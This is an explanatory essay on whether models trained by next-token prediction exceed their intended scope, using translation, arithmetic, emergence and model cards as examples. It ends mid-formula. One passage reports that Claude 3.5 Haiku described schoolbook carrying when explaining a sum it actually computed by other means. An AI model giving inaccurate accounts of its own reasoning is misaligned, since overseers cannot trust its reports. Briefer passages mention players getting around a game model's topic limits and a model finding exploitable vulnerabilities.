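# Can a model trained to predict the next token exceed its intended scope?

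## How next-token prediction works and why it teaches more than one task

A language model is a computer program that reads text and estimates how it will continue. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT begin their training with next-token prediction. Developers run the program over an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever comes next. This objective applies to any text and doesn't specify a task such as translation, arithmetic, coding or chess. Models trained this way can nonetheless do some of those things, occasionally very well, and people often describe the results as abilities that the developers never intended. Whether that description is fair depends first on what the training rewards, and then on what one takes its purpose to be.

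### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words, groups of digits or single symbols. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), a primer for non-specialists, describes the usual way of choosing a model's vocabulary, the set of tokens it can use. The vocabulary starts with every character. An automatic procedure then adds the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens as a single new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. GPT-2, the OpenAI model that Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

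Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Training needs no picking, because the true next token is already there in the text. The loss at that position is

loss = −ln p(true token),

that is, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The unit is the nat. Complete confidence in the right token costs nothing, and every halving of its probability adds ln 2, about 0.69 nats. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the sum of the losses measures how improbable the model found the text. Training works out which small change to each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers, about 1.5 billion of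 them in the largest GPT-2) would lower the loss, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch of text.

Suppose the text contains "17 + 25 =" and each two-digit number is one token. A model that has learned only that a two-digit number comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 90, gives "42" a probability of 1/90, for a loss of ln 90, or about 4.50 nats. If it has also learned that the last digit must be 2, nine candidates remain and the loss falls to ln 9, about 2.20. If it has learned to add the tens digits too, but not when to carry, it splits its probability evenly between 32 and 42 and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. A model that gives "42" a probability of 0.95 has a loss of about 0.05. Each step towards addition lowers the loss even though the objective contains no rule of addition, but memorising a table of sums would lower it just as much.

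If such tokens are one in a million, the improvement from 4.50 to 0.05 lowers the average loss by about 0.00000445 nats, too little for a developer watching only the average to notice that the model has learned to add. Radford and colleagues report that GPT-2 had a perplexity of 17.48 on a benchmark of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so this is roughly 2.86 nats per word, more than 600,000 times the gain from learning to add.

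*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) has a toy model of the same effect, in which competence is a list of separate skills and text requires skill *i* with frequency *p*ᵢ. The loss is roughly the sum of *p*ᵢ over the skills the model has not yet learned. If a few skills are common, many are rare, and the model learns the common ones first, the loss falls smoothly even though each rare skill appears suddenly. Real training runs may not fit this model so neatly, but there is some direct evidence that averages hide individual skills. In experiments on addition, *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) grouped tokens by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the digit positions fairly well but completely failed to isolate carrying. The experimenters could detect carrying only after they split each token's loss into parts, one for each of several directions in which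 the parameters were moving.

A rare skill is hard to see in the loss curve because the curve shows an average over many tokens. Training still picks up the signal because it uses the loss on each token, though tokens that depend on the skill contribute only rarely.

### Tasks inside ordinary text

Addition is one case of a general argument that most people first met in the GPT-2 paper. Radford and colleagues write that learning a single task means estimating p(output | input), the probability of each possible output given the input. A system for many tasks has to estimate p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence might need translating or summarising. A single string of text can contain the task, input and output, for instance an instruction to translate into French, an English sentence, and its French version. The web is full of such strings that nobody wrote as training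 examples. The GPT-2 researchers found a sentence in their training data that gives the phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its English translation, which a model has to translate the phrase to predict well.

Ordinary supervised training on a task uses the same loss as next-token prediction but counts it only on the output tokens. A model that reaches the lowest possible loss on the whole string therefore also reaches it on the output. In that sense, a good enough predictor must also perform the task.

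Radford and colleagues speculated that the same would hold beyond this tidy setting, on real web text, and they tested the idea. They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, 40 GB of text, and then gave it tasks with no further training. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 on F1, a measure of overlap with the right answer that runs to 100. That equalled or beat three of four baseline systems, though GPT-2 had used none of the dataset's more than 127,000 training examples. It did less well elsewhere, and OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the model, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it fell short of specialised systems on question answering, summarisation and translation.

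Hao (2025), in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*, gives the example of a text that introduces the Italian translation of "The cats saw the dogs" and stops just before giving it. Any strong predictor will expect a valid Italian sentence next. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of AI, uses a harder example, the transcript of an interview in which a physics professor gives a novel answer to a student. A model that could predict that answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to do the physics. This is true, but the argument doesn't show that training will produce such a model.

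In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) argues that models acquire cognitive skills indirectly, because accurate prediction requires understanding the preceding text, and understanding it requires those skills. For example, to guess what a character in a story will say next, it helps to separate what has happened from what the character knows. Nolfi compares this to natural selection, which rewards only replication but has produced walking and flight, and to robots that develop signalling when experimenters select them only for foraging. He adds that skills acquired this way tend to work together, because each is useful for prediction only in combination with the rest.

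Nolfi does not think this happens automatically, because a skill is less likely to develop the more indirectly it is linked to the rewarded task. He thinks three conditions make up for this in language models: prediction error is very informative about what a system can do, the supply of text is huge, and written language is more predictable than a physical system such as a robot's surroundings, where small differences grow into large ones. He also conjectures that this training produces only the kinds of abilities that human writers have.

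His first condition, that any improvement in skill lowers the error, needs the most scrutiny. The addition example supports it, though the error changes only in the sixth decimal place. But to reach the skill, a learner also needs the error to keep falling along the way, which is a separate requirement.

### What the objective rewards and what training finds

Radford and colleagues show that the two objectives share a minimum, then note that the problem becomes whether anyone can optimise the model that far in practice. In their preliminary experiments, large models did learn several tasks by predicting the next token, but much more slowly than under explicit supervision. GPT-2 never got near the minimum, and its loss on held-out text was still falling when they stopped training it.

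More training time does not always help either. In one simple puzzle, the model is given a scrambled list of the links in a graph, in which several paths fan out from a centre, and the node at the end of one path. It has to write out the route from the centre to that node. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes how next-token training fails on this puzzle. After the first step every node has exactly one successor, and during training the model sees the correct previous node each time, so it quickly learns to look up the successor. The loss on those later tokens disappears, so they no longer provide any signal about the one hard decision, which path to take at the start. The model then chooses a path at random. With five paths, its loss on that first token would stay at ln 5, about 1.61 nats, even though the answer follows from the prompt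 and finding it would lower the loss.

Multiplication gives a similar result. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that a transformer (the standard design for language models) fine-tuned on long multiplications learns the first two digits and the last digit of the product almost at once, and one more digit later. The loss on the middle digits then levels off, even though they are the only remaining source of error. The model can learn these digits with an additional training signal, so a lack of capacity is a poor explanation of the failure. Ordinary training settled on a partial solution that small changes could not improve. Both cases are artificial, and neither proves that a large model trained on web text would get stuck in the same places, but they show that a model does not always learn a skill that its objective rewards.

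The second gap is between likely text and correct text. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers and then explain the mistakes. A model that continues an exam question with a wrong option and the words "The answer is incorrect because" may therefore be predicting well. They conclude that sound reasoning in a model with only next-token training is "purely incidental" to its objective. That seems too strong if it means that the objective doesn't favour right answers at all. People who write "17 + 25 =" usually go on to write 42, so the loss is lower when the model predicts 42. But the objective favours right answers only to the extent that writers tend to give them.

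### Few-shot prompting

A model that continues text has to infer from the text what kind of continuation would fit. Radford and colleagues observed this difficulty when they tested GPT-2 on LAMBADA, in which the model must supply the final word of a passage. GPT-2 got 52.66% right, and most of its errors were words that could have continued the sentence but could not have ended it. When the researchers filtered out very common function words, as a rough way of requiring a word that could end the sentence, accuracy rose to 63.24% without any change to the model.

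Few-shot prompting addresses the same difficulty by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, the most likely continuation is a French word. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, mainly in this way. It distinguished zero-shot prompts, which contain only an instruction, from one-shot prompts, which include one example, and few-shot prompts, which typically include 10 to 100. None of these prompts changes the model's parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. For most tasks, larger models benefited more from examples.

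These gains might arise because the model learns a new task from the examples, or because it recognises a task from its training. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that leave this open. The difference matters for any claim that a model has gone beyond its training, because if the model is recognising a task, the examples only select from what was already there. Either way, a low score without examples may reflect an unclear request as much as a missing ability.

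### Base models and the assistants built on them

GPT-2 and the first GPT-3 are base models, which means they were trained only to predict the next token. Developers of the assistants of 2025 and 2026 add post-training after this stage, so next-token prediction alone did not produce those assistants.

Chan and colleagues describe the usual steps. Instruction tuning uses the same loss as before, but the texts are instructions paired with responses that fulfil them, and only the response tokens count. In preference tuning, each instruction has two responses, one marked as better, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. Reinforcement learning departs further from prediction. The model writes its own attempts, and training makes an attempt more likely when it earns a reward, for instance because a program passes its tests or a sum is correct. Training on rewards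 can therefore make an output more likely even if no one has ever written it, whereas next-token prediction can only raise the probability of tokens that appear in the training text.

When a current assistant does something surprising, that alone does not show what it learned from next-token prediction. How much the later training stages add is in dispute. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a common observation that reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly sharpens reasoning the base model could already produce, but adds that long runs can extend that reasoning. If that is broadly right, many of an assistant's abilities come from next-token prediction, but showing this for any one ability requires testing the base model.

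Only base models, then, test the question directly, and they are hard to test. Chan and colleagues stress that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one. Measurements on base models can also be a poor guide to performance after post-training. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA found that such measurements did not reliably predict how well their post-trained models would do on software tasks.

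The category of models trained only to predict the next token has become less clear-cut. Singhal and colleagues describe midtraining, a stage that frontier models now go through between pretraining and post-training. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), it keeps the next-token objective but adds selected specialist material and instructions. In the NVIDIA recipe, about 41% of the tokens come from records of proposed code changes and the problems they address, and another 10% from transcripts of AI agents working with software tools. The researchers exclude the tools' replies from the loss so that the model learns to produce only the agent's part. Radford and colleagues, by contrast, chose their web pages to avoid assuming in advance which tasks the model would perform. After midtraining, a model has still been trained only to predict tokens, but developers chose many of those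 tokens to prepare it for particular tasks.

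## Five ways to define what a model was meant to do

When people say that a model has exceeded its intended scope, they may mean in breadth or in level. A program trained to detect smiling faces exceeds its scope in breadth if it can also recognise whose faces they are, which is a different kind of task. It exceeds its scope in level if it judges smiles more accurately than the people who labelled its training photographs.

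To show that a model exceeds in level, one compares its performance with a chosen standard from the training examples, such as the average or the best. This doesn't require knowing what anybody wanted. To show that it exceeds in breadth, one needs a boundary around the intended tasks, which depends on how one describes them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a plant recogniser, which a developer might build for the whole world or only for the Pacific Northwest. Identifying a Chilean shrub would exceed the intended scope only under the narrower description.

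A model's intended scope could be defined by its training objective, its training data, the developer's documents, the developer's expectations, or the reasons people had for keeping and releasing the model.

### The training objective

Under this standard, a task is within scope if the training objective applies to its outputs. Next-token prediction assigns a probability to any sequence of tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary starts from single bytes, so Radford and colleagues could compute a probability for any string of Unicode characters, which cover nearly all the world's writing systems. Producing a French sentence, a chess move or a page of code is therefore within scope, even if the output is wrong.

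This standard is partly right. If translating a sentence correctly lowers the loss, then a model that learns to translate is doing what its training rewarded, and calling the skill a malfunction would be misleading. The standard is also easy to apply, since the objective is in the training code. But it covers everything a model can write in tokens, so it can't be used to distinguish a surprising ability from an ordinary one.

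On a stricter reading, prediction is the only intended task. Radford and colleagues describe language modelling as "the primary task they are trained for". Translation, summarisation and arithmetic then all fall outside the intended scope, and there is still no line between one task and another. Many arguments about unintended abilities come from people using different readings. Two people can agree on every fact about a model and its training, yet one says its arithmetic is unintended because the developers trained it only to predict words, and the other replies that arithmetic is just more prediction.

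### The training data

A task could instead be within scope if the training text contains examples of it. This definition sets a meaningful limit when the training text is narrow. A program trained only on weather reports has seen no chess games, so playing chess would be outside its scope.

The line is much harder to find for models trained on the web. Radford and colleagues collected pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points of approval from other users. They wanted demonstrations of tasks from as many domains and contexts as possible. Their training set therefore contains examples of many tasks that nobody listed.

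It is also unclear what counts as an example. CoQA, the set of conversational questions on which GPT-2 did fairly well, includes passages from news articles. About 15% of those articles were in GPT-2's training data, but none of the questions or answers were, because CoQA came out after the researchers had stopped collecting pages. The data presumably did contain many other questions with their answers. Answering CoQA's questions is therefore outside the data if an example has to be the same question, but inside it if another question of the same kind counts. If the data only has to contain the separate skills that a task combines, almost no task is outside it.

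Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data to check whether it included a given task. OpenAI never released GPT-2's training set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

Even with full access, the training data would be better evidence of how a model could have learned a task than of what anyone wanted it to do. Developers who download millions of pages have not read them, and under this standard an example included by accident counts as much as one that somebody looked for.

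### What developers put in writing

Developers can also say what a model is for, often in a model card, a short document that accompanies a trained model. Mitchell and colleagues proposed these cards after researchers found serious errors in commercial systems already in use, such as face detectors. The card's "Intended Use" section covers the main uses and users, as well as out-of-scope uses. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the out-of-scope list, which developers might use to warn, for instance, that an image classifier works only on black-and-white pictures.

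Under this standard, a task is in scope if the developer's documents include it, by name or in a general description, and out of scope if they exclude it. The documents are often public, so anyone can check them without guessing at the developer's motives. In some fields, such as medical devices, a maker's statements of purpose also have legal consequences.

The method suits the two models for which Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards, one that detects smiles and one that detects toxic comments. But Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, and developers of language models have done so.

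In its model card for GPT-2, OpenAI names AI researchers and practitioners as the main users, and expects them to study how large language models behave. It lists writing assistance, creative writing and entertainment as likely secondary uses, and does not support any use that requires the generated text to be true. (Hugging Face's *GPT-2 Medium*, a model download page, quotes these passages.) A card like this leaves most tasks undecided. For example, summarising news articles appears in neither list of uses, although Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-2 on it.

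The following year OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers and invited them to try it on "virtually any English language task". Its limits concerned harm. OpenAI reviewed each application before it could go live, and said it would cut off uses such as harassment and spam. Spam was therefore out of scope, even though writing it requires much the same ability as writing an advertisement, which was allowed.

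Anthropic's April 2026 card for Mythos Preview has no section on intended use. It refers readers to a general policy on prohibited and high-risk uses, and notes that a limited number of partners may use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. This permitted use is much narrower than what Anthropic trained the model to do. The card describes strong abilities in software engineering, reasoning and research, and says that post-training aimed to make the model an assistant with certain values. A partner who used Mythos Preview to plan a holiday would break the terms of access, even though planning a holiday is the sort of thing assistants are for.

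Out-of-scope lists are similarly ambiguous. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) finds that model cards exclude some uses because the developers did not design the model for them, and others because the stakes are too high. The card for Falcon-180B, for example, excludes production use without an adequate risk assessment. *Building Trust* (2024) uses "scope" differently, proposing a "Scope" field that would list known problems the producer will not fix, such as a lack of protection against prompt injection (instructions hidden in the text that a model processes). Only exclusions based on design give much evidence of what the developers were trying to build.

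The template in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) still has headings for intended and out-of-scope uses, but it lets developers describe a model as a general-purpose tool. A new kind of task can then hardly be outside the stated scope unless the card rules it out separately.

### What developers expected

People who call an ability unintended often mean that it surprised the developers. Lynch's *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* lists "surprising capabilities" that GPT-3's developers and early users demonstrated, such as writing essays and making websites from descriptions. Under this standard, a task is outside the intended scope if the developers did not expect the model to be able to do it.

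Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, explain why there are so many surprises of this kind. When developers increase a model's size, its training data and the computing power in the right proportions, the average loss falls along a power law. As a function of computing power *C*, it looks roughly like

loss ≈ *a* · *C*^(−*b*),

where *a* and *b* are positive constants that developers can estimate from smaller models. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line, so they can extend the line and predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained.

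The same method doesn't predict what the model will be able to do. Versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on a broad multiple-choice test, where guessing would give 25%. The version with 280 billion parameters scored 60%. The loss is an average, so it hides changes in individual skills, as in the addition example. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than a single day. Researchers dispute how abrupt such jumps are, but even a gradual improvement can surprise a developer who has measured only the loss.

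Other abilities surprise people because nobody has looked for them. To show this, Ganguli and colleagues chose a task that they thought no language model should perform, predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. They gave language models a few examples along with prompts from an earlier experiment with human participants, which was based on records from Broward County, Florida. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm designed for the purpose. When the prompts mentioned race, the model's rate of false predictions of reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92.

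The researchers acknowledge that neither system is reliable and warn that the records themselves contain errors and biases. Still, the model performed nearly as well as a specialised tool at a task that language models were not normally used for. Its developers had no particular reason to know this until someone wrote the prompts.

They also give the example of AI Dungeon, a video game whose makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made the model discuss any topic. This would have surprised the game's makers more than OpenAI, which had built GPT-3 to handle a wide range of text. Whether the players took the model outside its scope depends on which company's expectations define that scope.

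If a model's scope is what its developers expected, it also depends on when one asks. The first model to show an ability may surprise its developers, but they will expect the same ability from the next one. The second model could then give exactly the same answers to the same prompts and be within scope. It is also unclear how specific an expectation has to be. When OpenAI launched access to GPT-3, it said that surprising applications of AI appear frequently and that the uses of its models were hard to predict, so it expected surprises but couldn't name them. Written forecasts made before training would settle some of these questions by showing what the developers had thought likely.

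A more basic problem is that expecting something is different from intending it. Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models produced steadily more toxic text, meaning rude or disrespectful language. A developer could foresee this from the trend without wanting it. Teams also sometimes train a model in the hope of an ability they think it probably won't gain. If the ability appears, it is intended but unexpected.

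### What people keep a model for

Philosophers have a related problem with hearts and kidneys, which clearly have purposes although nobody wrote them down. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump, so pumping is the function and the noise is a by-product. In the 1980s, Ruth Millikan defined an organ's proper function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that led to their being copied. On this account, a diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping.

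Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas developed an account of function for artefacts, the things people make. It begins with the use plan, a series of actions for using an object to reach a goal. Designers normally pass on a plan with the object, but users can also invent their own. Roughly, the object's function is the capacity that people have good reason to think makes the plan work. For a language model, the use plan would include the prompt. *Building Trust* criticizes the intended-use part of a model card for telling readers who should use a model and for what, but not how. In Houkes and Vermaas's terms, such a card gives a goal without a complete plan.

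These accounts differ in detail but suggest a common standard for language models. A task is within scope if the model's ability to do it helps explain why people kept, copied, released or adopted the model.

By this standard, the scope can change while the model stays the same. OpenAI said it released the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 to help people detect text that GPT-2 had written, and to give other developers a test case of releasing a model in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. At that point the model was mainly an object of study. If a company then used it to draft advertisements, that would become part of its scope, at least for that company.

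In a more recent case, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers during testing. Because of these results, the company decided against a general release and gave the model to a few partners for cyber defence. Under the selection standard, finding vulnerabilities is therefore part of what the model is for, whether or not anyone at Anthropic aimed for it during training.

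The drawback is that a valuable ability soon becomes an intended one. Once customers want it, developers have a reason to release the model for that use and to train the next one to do it better. The claim that a product goes beyond its purpose may therefore stop being true within a year of launch, even if the product hasn't changed.

Models also go through more than one process of selection. Training keeps changes to a model's parameters because they lower the loss. On Wright's account, any skill that persists because it lowered the loss seems to have a function, even if nobody knows about it. Developers choose among finished models for other reasons, and users have different reasons again. Hugging Face shows more than 500,000 downloads of GPT-2 Medium in one month, but we can't tell from that number what people wanted the model for.

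### GPT-2 translates French

To test whether GPT-2 could translate, Radford and colleagues prompted it with example pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, and took the first sentence it produced as its translation. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

GPT-2 scored 11.5 when translating from French to English. This beat several earlier systems that also learned without paired translations, but was far below the 33.5 of the best such system at the time. From English to French it scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. Radford and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to GPT-2's strong command of English.

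The researchers had deliberately removed non-English pages from the training data. They later ran a language detector on the 40 GB of text and found only about 10 MB of French, or one part in 4,000. Earlier systems of this type typically learned from about 500 times as much French.

Nothing here suggests that GPT-2 translated better than its training examples, because people wrote most of those translations and presumably did much better. It may still have exceeded its intended scope in breadth, depending on which standard defines that scope.

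| Standard | Is French-to-English translation within scope? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Yes | The translation is a sequence of tokens. On the stricter reading, only prediction itself is in scope. |
| Training data | Yes, narrowly | A little French remained, some of it next to an English translation. |
| Developer's documents | Undecided | OpenAI's card neither lists translation as a use nor excludes it by name. |
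| Developer's expectations | No, if the surprise counts | The researchers wrote that the result surprised them. |
| Selection | No, at the time of release | OpenAI released the largest model for other reasons. |

The verdict on expectations is the least secure of these. Radford and colleagues used translation into French as their first example of how text can specify a task. They also cited as an inspiration an earlier finding that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had learned to translate names between languages. They then designed a test for translation, so they must have thought GPT-2 might manage some. They were surprised by how well it did after they had removed the foreign-language pages. If a task is outside the scope only when the model's makers never imagined the model doing it, translation from French was within the scope.

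The card's one general exclusion, which covers uses that require the text to be true, doesn't settle the matter either. A translation has to be faithful to the original rather than true, since a faithful translation of a false sentence is also false. But someone who relies on GPT-2 to translate a contract needs a true account of what the contract says, and OpenAI could reasonably say that it never supported that use.

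The training data raise a separate problem, because they differed from what OpenAI tried to include. Its filter worked on whole pages, so an English article that translated a French phrase such as "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" could get through. If the data standard counted only text that the developers meant to keep, it might exclude the French. However, they meant to keep the English articles, which included the translations.

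## Arithmetic

Arithmetic is easier to study than translation, because an answer is either right or wrong and researchers can generate as many new problems as they like. Translations are hard to score, and a test sentence may resemble the training text in ways nobody can trace. Arithmetic has also long been used in arguments about these models. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" to illustrate a limit they saw in learning from text alone. OpenAI published much larger tests of GPT-3 the same year.

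### GPT-3's scores

Brown and colleagues wrote ten tests with 2,000 random problems each. In eight of them, GPT-3 had to add or subtract numbers of up to two, three, four or five digits. The other two covered two-digit multiplication and short expressions such as 6+(4×8). Each problem was a question in English, for example "What is 48 plus 76?" GPT-3 had no calculator, and only a completely correct answer counted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the prompt began with 50 solved problems of the same kind.

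| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 4-digit addition | 5-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 2.85 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.05 |
| 175 billion | 100 | 80.4 | 25.5 | 9.3 | 29.2 |

Accuracy depended heavily on the number of solved examples in the prompt. The largest model got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples and 99.6% with one. More examples sometimes lowered accuracy. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% on two-digit addition with one example but only 55.5% with 50, so the gap between it and the largest model depends partly on the prompt.

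To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, the researchers searched its training data for the three-digit problems, written either with a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search would miss a sum set out in columns, but even if it missed nine out of ten, memorised answers would account for less than a tenth of the problems, whereas GPT-3 solved 80% of the additions. Its errors also looked like mistakes in calculation, such as failing to carry a 1.

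Still, how often numbers appear in text does matter. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that GPT-3 could add some common long numbers, such as 12345678 and 87654321, though it was generally poor at large numbers. The survey also cites evidence that models' arithmetic scores correlate strongly with how often the numbers appear in their training text. A model that had learned the schoolbook method perfectly would not show this pattern.

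### Sudden or gradual improvement

GPT-3's arithmetic became a standard example of an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines this as an ability that smaller models lack and larger ones have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper reports that three-digit addition and subtraction emerged in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. The threshold varies between models. On a test that mixed three-digit sums with two-digit products, GPT-3 scored clearly above zero at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA only at 68 billion.

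Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. They rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gives partial credit, and found that the scores rose smoothly with model size.

To see why, suppose that an answer has five digits and that a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets the whole answer right with probability

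*p* × *p* × *p* × *p* × *p* = *p*⁵.

If *p* is 0.6, the model gets three of the five digits right on average but the whole answer right only 8% of the time. It gets the whole answer right 59% of the time when *p* is 0.9, and 95% of the time when *p* is 0.99. As *p* rises steadily, accuracy on whole answers therefore stays nearly flat for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

GPT-3's score of 9.3% on five-digit addition corresponds to a *p* of about 0.62, and the 13-billion-parameter model's 0.05% corresponds to about 0.22. By this estimate, slightly less than a threefold improvement per digit produced a 186-fold improvement in the share of fully correct answers. The 0.05% score is very rough, since it represents one right answer in 2,000 problems.

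The formula doesn't explain why GPT-3 does so much worse on longer numbers. Its three-digit score implies a *p* of about 0.93. At that accuracy, it would get about 70% of five-digit sums right instead of 9%. Each digit must therefore be harder to get right in longer numbers, whatever the scoring rule.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They warned that exact scoring can hide small, steady gains, and showed for six tasks that the loss on the right answer was already falling in models whose exact scores were close to chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because models also improved abruptly on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) supports them on this point. It rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model gave the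 right option, and still found a tipping point once the training loss fell below a certain value. However, those exams cover many subjects, so the result is weak evidence about what happened with addition.

Other critics doubt that partial credit measures the right thing. Edit distance, a common version, counts the changes needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that on a word-unscrambling task this measure was only weakly related to getting the word right, and did not separate easy problems from hard ones. The same problem arises in arithmetic: if a model is asked for 4,237 + 3,871 and answers 2,108, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is 6,000 too low. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that it matters what a score means for mastery of the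 task, as well as whether its curve is smooth.

For addition, Schaeffer and colleagues seem to be right that much of the suddenness comes from requiring every digit to be correct. But anyone who uses a sum needs every digit to be correct, and models gained most of their usefulness for addition between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The dispute matters more for what developers could have foreseen. Developers who plotted correct digits would have had some warning, but only if they had already thought to measure addition.

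### How a model adds

Researchers study how models add by examining the values they compute internally during a calculation. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, summarise a finding by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) that models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. To add *a* and *b*, the model combines their positions on the helix to get the position for *a* + *b*.

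A helix is useful because the distance along it gives a number's size, and the angle gives its remainder after division by some fixed number. If one full turn is 10, then 6, 16 and 26 all sit at the same angle, six tenths of the way round. For 36 + 59, the angles are six tenths and nine tenths of a turn. They add up to one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, at the angle for numbers ending in 5. The model gets the last digit this way without carrying. Real models use several turn lengths at once.

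In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced this same sum through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, say, and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. But when they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

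This mismatch makes sense for a system trained on human writing. The web contains many explanations of carrying, which the model can learn to reproduce, but no description of how the model itself adds. The model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates. The trace is also limited, since it covers only one model and small sums, and relies on a simplified stand-in for parts of the model.

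Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) describe models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". Each heuristic is a simple rule in part of the network. It responds to a pattern in the numbers, such as the answer falling in a certain range, and makes matching answers more likely. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) note in *AI-rithmetic* that each mechanism is flawed, but several together favour the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues mainly studied Llama models and problems short enough for the whole answer to be a single token.

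These rules can be very reliable on small numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tested models on simple addition. The base versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters got everything right, and two other base models got at least 98.5%. None of the four had any post-training, so next-token prediction is enough to teach a model to add small numbers. It is less clear that this training teaches a general method. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied a small Google model, Gemma-2-2b, on sums of up to nine digits and concluded that the model had not learned general rules for addition.

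A model that does arithmetic with a collection of imperfect rules can solve many sums that never appeared in its training, which a table of memorised answers could not. But it can also fail on longer numbers, where the schoolbook method would still work. People often argue about whether models memorise sums or really calculate them, and neither description fits this kind of model well.

### Adding and multiplying long numbers

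Bie and colleagues tested several 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on sums of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They gave 100 problems at each length and told the models to write only the answer. Every model without a tool fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error explain most of the failures, accounting for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. In one, the model lines the numbers up wrongly, as if it had shifted one of them a few places before adding. In the other, it makes a mistake about carrying where a column adds up to exactly 9 or 10, so that a small error decides whether there is a 1 to carry. About a fifth of columns are like this. Bie and colleagues found that models often get them wrong independently of one another. With *n* such columns and an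 error rate of *e* at each, the chance of avoiding all these errors is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

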